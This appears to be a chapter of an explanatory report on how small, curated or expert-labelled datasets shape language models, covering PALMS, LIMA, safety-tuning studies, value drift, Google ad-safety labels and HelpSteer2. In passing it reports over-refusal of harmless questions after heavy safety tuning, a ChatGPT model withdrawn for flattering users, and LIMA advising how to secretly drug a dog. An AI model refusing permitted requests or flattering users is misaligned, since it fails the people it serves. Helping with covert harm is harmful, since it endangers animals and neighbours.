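Choosing experts from the group a post is about doesn't produce a single standard either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses disagreements within each community. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that even board-certified psychiatrists did not agree reliably on whether AI systems' answers were therapeutically appropriate. The study attributes this to different clinical philosophies, which averaging the ratings would not reconcile.

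## PALMS and LIMA: fine-tuning on 80 and on 1,000 chosen examples

The hate speech classifiers learned from one-word labels on other people's text, but chatbots learn much of their behavior from demonstrations, which pair a question with an answer that the developer wants the model to imitate. Developers fine-tune a language model on demonstrations after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. PALMS used only 80 demonstrations and LIMA used only 1,000, and both changed the model's behavior a great deal.

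### Eighty answers for GPT-3

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), both at OpenAI, tried to change what GPT-3 wrote about sensitive subjects in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. GPT-3 was OpenAI's main family of language models at the time. They chose eight subjects, including health, relationships, injustice and terrorism, and wrote a position on each. Their position on politics was that the model should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were being undermined. On human characteristics, they wrote that it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards.

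They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy. At least some of these had little to do with the positions, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing and another about how validation differs from cross-validation. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted subjects on which early versions had done badly.

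A professional writer wrote the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. For the ten targeted questions, the writer worked from an outline of what each answer should convey. The researchers checked the other 70 answers against their positions and edited them. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the resulting model wrote poorly and tended to give more biased answers.

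The researchers first ran trials on the largest model to see how many examples they needed. Punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples, so the researchers started with 70. These are largely measures of form, and the trials didn't establish how many examples it takes to teach a position. They revised the dataset once, after testing the first version.

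### Results at eight model sizes

The final test had 40 questions, five on each subject, and each model answered every question three times. Three paid evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the positions, without knowing which model wrote it. Solaiman and Dennison ran the test on eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). At each size, they compared the model trained on the 80 answers with the original GPT-3 and with a control model fine-tuned on 100 neutral snippets from books and Wikipedia.

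Models trained on the 80 answers scored higher than the others at every size, and the largest models improved most. At 175 billion parameters, the average rating rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.38 to 3.58 on politics, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the model can't simply have memorized the right answers. Solaiman and Dennison think it drew on similar text from its pretraining, and suggest that this method could teach a model almost any position.

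A model with a good average rating can still give harmful answers. On abuse and violence, the largest model's average rating rose from 2.86 to 3.93. In one fairly typical answer, it told a child who described sexual abuse by a teacher that this was grooming and that the child should tell somebody, but it also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice.

The researchers also measured toxicity with Google's Perspective API. At the largest size, the original model had the highest score, the model trained on the 80 answers had the lowest, and the control model was in between, so good prose alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the control is a weak test of whether the positions mattered, because its snippets weren't answers to questions. The 80 answers also taught the model to respond in a calm, encyclopedic style, which would probably lower toxicity whatever positions the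 answers took. Solaiman and Dennison suggest a better control, a dataset written to promote the opposite values.

Fine-tuning did little damage to the largest model's other abilities. The researchers ran 18 tests, mostly of arithmetic, vocabulary and general knowledge. Scores changed by less than one percentage point on 11 of them (12 according to the paper's summary), and the biggest change was a fall of 2.1 points in six-digit addition.

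A check of word associations gave more mixed results. The models completed prompts such as "She was very" 800 times each, and the researchers recorded the most common descriptive word. For women, the original models' top words included "Mom", "Breasts" and a slur. After training on the 80 answers, they included "Independent", but also "Tomboy", which the researchers considered a new bias towards masculinity. For Muslims, the largest model's top word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", while two of the smaller models produced "Isil" and "Terrorism". A single top word is a crude measure, but these results suggest that training a model on chosen positions can change other associations unintentionally.

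### Whose positions the model learned

The two researchers chose the positions themselves, drawing on US law and United Nations human rights guidelines, and they describe the result as "just according to one cultural lens". Their position on health opposes treating non-conventional medicine, including traditional herbal medicine, as a scientific alternative to medical treatment. They noted that stressing love in the model's advice on when to propose marriage could conflict with marriage customs outside the West. They also warn that setting positions for large groups of people risks marginalizing minorities.

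The evaluators scored answers against the same positions, so a high rating means that an answer agreed with Solaiman and Dennison. It doesn't show that the evaluators shared the view, or that the public would. PALMS therefore tests whether 80 examples can teach a model a written policy, and it gives good evidence that they can.

### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA* (short for "less is more for alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange (a group of question-and-answer websites), 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The questions varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

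LIMA tests the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

Crowd annotators compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA needed far less fine-tuning data than its competitors. All these systems are long obsolete.

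The most relevant comparison for dataset size was with the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Annotators tended to prefer LIMA's answers. However, the datasets also differed in who wrote them, since an OpenAI model generated Alpaca's examples and people wrote most of LIMA's. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the people who wrote test prompts had been in contact with those who wrote training prompts. LIMA may therefore have had some advantage on the test.

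### Diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues also ran smaller experiments to find out why so few examples had been enough. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

To test diversity, LIMA compared a model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with one trained on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every question is about how to do something. The Stack Exchange model did significantly better. To test quality, it compared training on filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and the model trained on filtered answers scored about half a point higher. To test quantity, it increased the filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold, and the scores didn't improve.

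The quality result is the most relevant to careful labeling, but the quality filters selected answers for traits such as a high score from the site's users, a suitable length and no first person. None of these filters checked whether people agreed with the values in an answer. The quantity result also depends on the grader, ChatGPT, whose scores might not rise if a model trained on more data made fewer mistakes in longer or more technical answers.

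Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, found that whether a small or a large dataset worked better depended on the test. They fine-tuned two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or a much larger set. For MPT-7B, the larger set had about 59,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them from conversations between crowd workers and Anthropic's language models. For MPT-30B, it had about 56,000, and combined a filtered part of the first set with reading comprehension, math and other tasks. When GPT-4 judged answers to open-ended questions, it preferred the LIMA version of MPT-30B 60.7% of the time. But the LIMA versions did worse on standard benchmarks, which mostly have short factual answers. The LIMA version of MPT-7B fell behind in world knowledge, problem solving and reading comprehension.

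Jha and colleagues found that random subsets of the large datasets matched the full sets on the benchmarks, using 5,000 examples for the smaller model and 1,000 for the larger one. The training examples had to resemble the test, and a mixture of LIMA's examples and a random subset did well on both kinds of test. The researchers also warn that GPT-4's ratings may simply reflect a bias toward long answers with bullet points, which LIMA's training encouraged.

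### Small sets of safety examples

LIMA's training data included 13 toxic or malicious requests, each paired with an answer that refused at least part of the request and explained why. Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts, and it gave safe answers to 80% of them. Only six of the ten answers to prompts with malicious intent were safe, compared with 18 of the other 20, so 13 examples were evidently too few to make the model reliable. The model did worse when the malice was only implied. When one user wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food without the neighbors noticing, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

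In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of adding more safety examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and two other models on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus between 100 and 2,000 examples of safe answers to harmful requests. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote these answers, most of which were refusals, and the researchers reviewed them.

The researchers read answers to malicious instructions from the model trained without safety examples, and 44 of the first 50 were unsafe. Harmfulness started to fall with 100 safety examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000. The model's general abilities barely changed. On a test of yes-or-no reading questions, for example, it scored 77.16 without safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000.

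But at 2,000 the model had become too cautious. Bianchi and colleagues gave it 50 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", and more than half of its answers showed exaggerated caution. They suspect that the training data had too few harmless questions of this kind. If so, the model had learned to refuse whenever it saw certain words, and training on more refusals strengthened the habit. As with systematic label error, adding more data of the same kind makes the problem worse. Fixing it would require different examples, including dangerous-sounding questions that the model should answer.

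Safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less well against harmful instructions than examples phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Even the model with no safety training usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would write an argument for the same claim when told to. Testing only its stated opinions would have made it seem much safer than it was.

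### Why this doesn't settle consensus against crowds

Neither PALMS nor LIMA compared consensus labels with crowd labels. Both trained models on demonstrations, which contain far more information than labels. LIMA's examples average about 750 tokens, or pieces of words, whereas a label of "toxic" or "not toxic" gives a model at most one bit of information. So 1,000 labels may not be enough to train a good toxicity classifier, even though 1,000 long answers can change a chatbot's behavior.

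Neither PALMS nor LIMA had several people agree on the values in its examples by voting, adjudication or deliberation. In PALMS, two researchers set the positions and a hired writer put them into words. Three evaluators judged each answer, but only after the model was trained, and they applied positions the researchers had already chosen. Zhou and colleagues had no written positions for LIMA. The values in the 200 examples they wrote themselves are presumably their own, or whatever they thought a helpful assistant should express.

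Large numbers of untrained internet users helped select more than half of LIMA's small, "carefully curated" dataset through their votes, though the researchers also applied their own filters. For the 400 Stack Exchange examples, the researchers chose questions with high scores and took the top-rated answer to each, provided that its score was at least 10. They picked the 150 Reddit stories from among the most upvoted posts. They noted that on most of Reddit, jokes often get more votes than serious answers, so they selected the Reddit examples by hand.

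The large dataset in the main comparison wasn't crowd-labeled either, since a language model wrote it. To compare consensus labels with crowd labels, researchers would need one set of answers that a group had agreed on, a larger set in the same style from individuals, and an evaluation standard that favors neither. Preference datasets such as HelpSteer2, which keeps only ratings on which annotators largely agree, come closer to meeting these conditions.

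### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

The hypothesis still matters here because it might explain when a small dataset is enough. If values are part of a model's style, a few hundred examples could be enough. If applying values requires reasoning about situations the model hasn't seen, a small dataset might teach only the tone of a good answer.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found this kind of gap in mathematics. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's examples or 1,000 worked math problems. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers to math questions 84.4% of the time, but that model answered only 14.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.5% for the model trained on math. In a separate analysis, formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers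 added more. A judge that rewards tone could mislead just as much on moral questions, which have no answer key to expose the mistake.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) included safety in its test. A language model processes text through many layers, and the final layer turns the result into a probability for each possible next word. Chen and colleagues took the pretrained version of Llama 2 and changed only this final layer, training it so that the model imitated Llama 2-Chat, the version Meta had tuned for conversation and safety. They argued that any improvement must then come from a change in word choice and not from better reasoning.

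The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Lower is better for toxicity and harm.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Toxicity | Harm | Correct math answers | Truthful, informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.77 | 3.84 | 3.7% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 0.86 | 4.63 | 5.8% | 42% |
| Prompted with a few sample answers | 0.00 | 1.29 | 4.9% | 41% |
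| Only the final layer changed | 0.00 | 1.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 0.00 | 1.00 | 23.0% | 68% |

Changing the final layer reproduced all of Llama 2-Chat's improvement in safety and toxicity but only about half of its improvement in math. Safety looks superficial on these tests, perhaps partly because they mostly measure whether a model goes along with a plainly harmful or toxic request. A model can pass by starting with a refusal, and Chen and colleagues found that the pretrained and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens of an answer. Judging whether a borderline joke is offensive could be much harder to learn, and the researchers didn't test it.

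Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples made the model more toxic and more harmful than it had been after pretraining alone. Bianchi and colleagues had warned that a model that learns to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too unless its training includes safety. Prompting the model with a few sample answers, without fine-tuning, removed nearly all the measured harm, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained very little about safety, and training the model to be generally helpful didn't make up for that.

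More recent work supports the hypothesis in a revised form. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, thought that critics and supporters were arguing past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". They define the complexity of a task T as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score δ on it. If the program may also use a pretrained model θ, this becomes

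C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program's length includes any examples or new parameters it uses to adapt the model. In this form, the hypothesis is that many tasks that need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

No method can compute this minimum exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the shortest programs they could find. Before adaptation, the pretrained models they tested solved less than 30% of a set of school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), roughly the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the score of one of them, with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

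They accept that performance often keeps improving with more data, as Raghavendra and colleagues had found, but they don't think this refutes the hypothesis. A short program can produce a good score even if a perfect score needs a much longer program. They also object to Chen and colleagues' method, because changing only the final layer gave lower scores than other programs of similar length. The disagreement is largely about how good a score has to be before a task counts as learned.

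None of this shows how easily a model learns values. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested math, translation and following instructions, and they write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. Their definition also needs a rule for scoring every answer. An answer key supplies that rule for math, but for a PALMS test question such as "Should two men be allowed to marry?", somebody has to decide which answers are good before anyone can measure how short a program would teach a model to give one.

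### Experiments on values themselves

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured models' positions directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on either Alpaca or WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, covering 11 subjects. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

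The models' positions changed early in training and depended on the dataset. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of training. On Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only one point, while the supportive share rose by 15. Neither dataset was assembled to teach views on immigration. The researchers think WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote answers in the conversations and tended to avoid taking sides.

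A second stage of training, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed positions less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard datasets, where the better and worse answers often express nearly the same values. When they built pairs with clearly different values, this stage could change a model's positions too. Early fine-tuning data can therefore set a model's values by accident, and later preference data may not correct them unless it contrasts values on purpose. The quick change fits the hypothesis fairly well if a pretrained model can already express many positions and fine-tuning selects among them. But in that case fine-tuning selects positions as well as a format, so it matters a great deal who writes the examples.

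What happens when the examples disagree? Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They varied the share of training examples that carried each group's majority answer from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. Then they counted how often a model's answer matched each group and calculated

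agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

On questions that the training had covered with different wording, models went further towards the larger group than the data did. If a model had matched the proportions in its training data, a dataset with 70% Democratic answers would have given an agreement of 0.7. The same shift appeared when Liu and colleagues used the probabilities that a model gave to all the answers, so having to pick one answer wasn't the only cause. The models also moved towards the larger group on questions that the training hadn't covered, though by less. Models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the proportions in the data.

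Keeping a minority's answers in the training set therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give those answers at the same rate. The study leaves out minorities within each group because it treats a group's most common answer as the whole group's view, so Republicans who disagreed with most Republicans aren't represented separately.

Liu and colleagues were able to reverse the imbalance in one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They first trained the model to prefer Democratic or Republican answers to various degrees, then fine-tuned it again on demonstrations. When each side supplied between 40% and 60% of the demonstrations, the model returned to agreeing equally with both, whatever its initial preference. When the second round instead used pairs of better and worse answers, an even mixture changed the model's preference little, and a strong initial preference disappeared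 only if the opposing group's answers were a clear majority of the data.

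## Ad safety at Google: a few hundred expert labels against 100,000 crowd labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) compares expert labels with crowd labels for the same judgment, which PALMS and LIMA did not do. Krause and Chang work at Google Ads, where classifiers detect clickbait and other ads that break company policy. A small language model performed as well when trained on a few hundred expert labels as on about 100,000 crowd labels, and a larger model performed much better with the expert labels. Few experiments compare the two kinds of dataset so directly, but the expert labels also covered different ads, in different proportions.

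### How the method chooses ads

Fewer than 1% of the ads in Google's traffic are clickbait, so experts who labeled a random sample would spend nearly all of their scarce time on harmless ads. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra et al., 2024) describes an earlier Google system that relied on a prompted language model, partly because limited human review made training data expensive.

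Krause and Chang used active learning, in which a model helps decide which items people should label next. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that pick items the model is unsure about from methods that pick items unlike those already in the training set. Krause and Chang's method does some of both.

The developers prompt a language model with a description of clickbait, and it labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign. Software then clusters similar ads within each label. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model has given different labels to similar ads, so it has probably made mistakes. The software finds the most similar pairs of ads with opposite labels in each overlap, and experts label them. If there are too many pairs to review, priority goes to those that cover more of the variety in the data.

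The developers randomly split the expert labels into training and test sets. They fine-tune the model on the training set, measure its agreement with the experts on the test set, and repeat with the new model. They stop when the model agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, or when it stops improving. Even experts disagree about many of these ads, so Krause and Chang didn't assume that each ad has one correct label, and they scored the models by Cohen's kappa with the experts instead of by accuracy.

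### The scores

Krause and Chang fine-tuned two small versions of Google's Gemini model, Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion), on two ad-safety tasks that they don't name. They called one task more complex because experts agreed on it less. Each task had about 100,000 crowd labels, and about 5% were positive, meaning that the ad broke the policy.

The expert datasets were about 40% positive. Six rounds produced about 400 training examples and 250 test examples for the easier task, and five rounds produced about 250 training examples and 150 test examples for the harder one.

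| Agreement (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd labels with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Nano-2 trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Nano-2 trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Nano-1 trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Nano-1 trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.24 | 0.13 |

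The expert labels raised the larger model's kappa by 55% to 65% but made almost no difference to the smaller model's. Every model stopped improving well below the experts' agreement with each other. If the model and the experts both marked about 40% of the ads as positive, a kappa of 0.56 means they disagreed on about 21% of ads, and 0.38 means about 30%. By the same calculation, two experts disagreed on 9% to 11%.

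The test sets are small, and Krause and Chang don't give margins of error. By a rough calculation, the 95% margin on a kappa from 150 ads is about 0.15 in either direction, as large as the gain on the harder task. With 250 ads the margin is about 0.11, so the gain of 0.20 on the easier task is less likely to be due to chance.

The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no scores. In the experiments, the training sets shrank by a factor of 250 to 400. The number of labels a model needs also depends on how developers train it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and gets rewards for good ones, could need 10 to 100 times less data than ordinary fine-tuning.

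### Why crowd error is too small an explanation

The crowd probably agreed with the experts on most ads, so its labels were not simply bad. If both groups marked about 40% of the expert-labeled ads as positive, kappas of 0.59 and 0.41 mean that they disagreed on only about 20% and 28% of them. Even if every disagreement was a random mistake by the crowd, the effective-sample rule, n(1 − 2e)², makes 100,000 crowd labels equivalent to about 36,000 clean labels on the easier task and 19,000 on the harder one, compared with the 400 and 250 labels the experts supplied.

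Systematic error could do more damage, because the model would learn it. But if Nano-2 had learned to reproduce the crowd's answers on these ads, mistakes included, its kappa with the experts would have been about 0.59 and 0.41, slightly better than the version trained on expert labels. The version trained on crowd labels scored 0.36 and 0.23, so it had failed to learn even the crowd's standard for these ads. The crowd dataset was probably a poor preparation for this test, either because it contained too few borderline ads or because so few of its ads were positive. The model wasn't simply too small, since the same model did much better after training on a few hundred expert examples.

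### Class balance

A model trained on the crowd labels learns that violations are rare, so it needs strong evidence before it flags an ad. For example, an ad might have features that are 1.5 times as common in violations as in benign ads. In a test set with 40% violations, the odds that this ad breaks the policy are 1.5 × 40/60 = 1, a probability of 50%. In a dataset with 5% violations, the odds are 1.5 × 5/95 = 0.079, a probability of about 7%, so a model that had learned this dataset perfectly would classify the ad as benign.

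The developers could correct for this without any new labels. They could lower the probability threshold for flagging an ad, or train on all of the roughly 5,000 positive crowd labels and about 7,500 of the benign ones, which would match the expert data's 40% share of positives. Krause and Chang don't report trying either.

Readers can't tell from kappa alone whether such a correction would have worked. On a test with 40% violations, a model that catches 35% of them and wrongly flags 3% of benign ads has a kappa of about 0.36, and it may only need a lower threshold. A model that flags the right number of ads but misclassifies 31% of all ads has about the same kappa, and a new threshold wouldn't help it much. Krause and Chang would have had to report missed violations and false alarms separately for readers to distinguish these cases.

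Imbalance can also make the labels worse. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, describe a later Google system for detecting ads that are offensive in combination with a search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. They found that annotators struggle to stay focused and consistent when almost everything they see is harmless. A more balanced set of ads might therefore have improved the crowd's labels as well as the model's training.

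### Choosing items near the decision boundary

The decision boundary separates the items a model would label one way from those it would label the other way. A simple case shows why labels near it can be valuable. Suppose all ads lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to how exaggerated they are, and those above an unknown cutoff count as clickbait. An expert's label on the ad at the midpoint shows which half contains the cutoff. Labeling the middle of that half narrows the cutoff's location to a quarter of the line, and after n such labels the remaining interval has length 2^−n.

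Random labels narrow the interval only to about 1/n, so ten well-chosen labels narrow it as much as about a thousand random ones. The MIT course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* give the same two rates. Real ads vary in many more ways than this, and the search also depends on correct labels, because one wrong label at the start sends it into the wrong half.

In *Is More Data Better?* (2022), Kirk, Vidgen and Hale tested the effect of choosing which comments to label, without changing label quality. They took existing labels for personal attacks on Wikipedia and for abusive tweets that Founta and colleagues collected, and built sets of 20,000 comments in which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. They then trained a small language model by adding labels, 50 at a time, for the comments it was least confident about, and compared the result with training on all 20,000 labels.

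When 5% of the Wikipedia comments were abusive, the model trained on selected comments passed the full dataset's F1 of 0.807 after about 300 labels and peaked at 0.855. A few hundred selected examples can therefore beat many thousands even when the labels are equally good. At 50% abuse, training on selected comments and training on the full dataset both gave an F1 of 0.920. Results on the tweets were similar, with selection adding 0.012 at 5% abuse and nothing at 50%.

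Kirk and colleagues explain that the model tended to select abusive comments, which made its training set more balanced. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of selection, because it sets the best score from a series of training rounds against a single score for the full dataset. Still, the gain on the Wikipedia comments suggests that a small dataset can outperform a larger one largely because its classes are better balanced.

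Hakimi and colleagues found much less benefit from selection in their German TikTok comments. They started with 30 labeled comments and tested four active learning methods for choosing 500 more. None reliably beat random choice, whether people or language models supplied the labels. But a language model had already removed comments that weren't about immigration, and roughly a fifth of the rest were hostile, so even a random sample contained plenty of positive examples. Google's ads were closer to Kirk and colleagues' hardest case, and selection probably mattered much more there.

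### The missing combinations

To separate label quality from selection, Krause and Chang would have needed to train models on crowd labels for the selected ads and on expert labels for random ads. The first would have required only some extra training, because they already had those crowd labels from calculating the crowd's agreement with the experts.

Expert labels on random ads would have been harder to arrange. At a 5% violation rate, 400 random ads contain only about 20 violations, so the developers would also have needed a random sample with the same 40% share of violations as the selected one. To measure the effect of repeated rounds, they would have had to compare several rounds with a single round that produced the same number of labels.

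Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, tested the main missing combinations on a medical task. Annotators highlighted the words that describe treatments in clinical trial abstracts. The researchers already had crowd labels for 4,741 abstracts. They paid medically trained experts to relabel 1,000 that a model predicted would be hard for the crowd, and another 1,000 chosen at random. Then they trained the same kind of model on each set and tested the models on abstracts that other medical experts had labeled.

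| Training abstracts | F1 with expert labels | F1 with crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hard | 66.72 | 58.45 |
| 1,000 random | 67.04 | 60.52 |
| All 4,741 | Not tested | 65.25 |

Here the source of the labels mattered much more than the choice of abstracts. Expert labels raised F1 by 8.3 points on the hard abstracts and 6.5 on the random ones. Choosing hard abstracts didn't help with either kind of label, and with crowd labels it lowered F1 by two points. A thousand expert-labeled abstracts also worked better than nearly five times as many crowd-labeled ones. Crowd workers rarely highlighted the wrong words but missed many they should have marked, probably because they lacked medical knowledge.

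Selecting hard abstracts for the experts helped when Yang and colleagues combined expert and crowd labels. F1 was 70.33 when experts relabeled the 1,000 hard abstracts and the rest kept their crowd labels, compared with 68.34 when experts relabeled 1,000 random abstracts instead. This supports Waseem's idea of sending experts the items that a crowd finds difficult, and suggests that Google might have done better by keeping its crowd labels and adding the expert ones.

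The medical results don't apply directly to ad safety. Whether a passage describes a treatment is a factual question, whereas an ad's label can depend on values. Only one expert labeled each abstract, so these weren't consensus labels. "Hard" also meant that the crowd was likely to make mistakes, not that a model was unsure.

But expertise plausibly helps more on hard items in ads too. Crowd labels near the decision boundary may be too unreliable to train a model well, as when Leonardelli and colleagues trained an offensive-tweet classifier only on three-to-two votes and it did poorly. Google's gain could come partly from selecting items near the boundary and partly from having experts who label them reliably enough for the selection to help. The crowd-trained model didn't match even the crowd's own answers, which is the best evidence that label quality doesn't fully explain the gain.

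### Testing on borderline ads

The test ads came from the same selection process as the expert-labeled training ads, and the same experts labeled both. The models trained on the expert labels had therefore been trained on similar borderline ads, with similar proportions of violations, labeled by the same standard as the test ads. But the selection may also have lowered these models' scores if later rounds picked ads that were especially hard for them to classify.

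Neither effect shows how well the classifiers would do on ordinary ads, where violations are rare and most cases are easy. Suppose that 1% of ads break a policy, and that a classifier catches them all but flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 ads, it would flag 100 correctly and 990 wrongly. Training on data with 40% positives can encourage such overflagging. Krause and Chang write that Google's production systems maintained or improved quality with less data, but they don't report false alarms on normal traffic.

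### What the experts agreed on

Krause and Chang write that Google's expert labels need a pairwise kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably. Their own results don't quite fit this threshold, since the experts reached only 0.78 on the harder task, yet the larger model's relative gain was bigger there than on the easier one. "Reliably" may allow for exceptions, and the threshold seems to come from wider experience at Google that they don't describe. They promised another post about how to reach that level of agreement. As of December 2026, neither that post nor an independent test of the method seems to have appeared.

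A high threshold would make some sense for this method, because each wrong label has more influence in a training set of 250 than in one of 100,000, and the method selects ads that are easy to get wrong. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that active learning usually assumes that each item has one true label and that annotators supply it without error. Both assumptions can fail when careful annotators disagree. A model may be uncertain about an ad because it needs more training or because people differ over the ad. A single expert label can help if the model needs more training, but it would hide any disagreement between people.

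The experts were applying Google's policies, so their high agreement doesn't show that the public shares the values behind those policies. The same limit applies to agreement under the detailed guidelines in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

Krause and Chang write that ad-safety cases require "interpretation and deliberation, even among policy experts". But they don't say whether the experts discussed their labels, or how they chose a training label when two experts disagreed. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether discussion improved the labels.

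In Kumar and colleagues' later system, a panel of policy experts settled some disagreements between individual experts and a Gemini model that rated ads. The panel sided with the model more often than with the experts, so even an expert's label can be unreliable for a borderline ad. Kumar and colleagues also used majority votes, dropped inconsistent annotators, had experts review likely mistakes and searched for borderline ads. Their final classifier cut the number of offensive ads shown by more than 80% compared with an older one. But they changed the model as well as the data, so this result also can't separate the effect of better labels from that of better examples.

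## HelpSteer2 and ChatGPT's user votes: filtered ratings and mass feedback

The chip company NVIDIA, unlike Google, published detailed rules for handling disagreement between annotators when it released HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each rated by several annotators. In April 2025, OpenAI added votes from ordinary ChatGPT users to its training, then withdrew the resulting model within days because it flattered people. Both companies collected judgments about what makes a good answer and used them to reward a chatbot during training.

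### How ratings train a reward model

Nobody can write down a rule that scores every possible answer, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual method. Annotators see a question with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

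P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices more probable. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model has learned to give long answers high scores for no good reason, the chatbot will learn to write long answers.

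Suppose that three of four annotators prefer A. If the developer trains on all four choices, the best lead for A is log 3, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. If the developer trains only on the majority vote, there is no best lead, because a larger one always fits the label better. Training on the majority vote loses the same information as replacing a soft label with a majority label.

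Developers can also have annotators rate each answer separately and train the model to predict the ratings. NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer2.

### How NVIDIA built HelpSteer2

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took more than 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them, and gave extra weight to the most complex prompts. For each prompt they collected two answers from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own language models.

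About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the labeling company Scale AI, rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The researchers then kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely.

They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that suits ratings:

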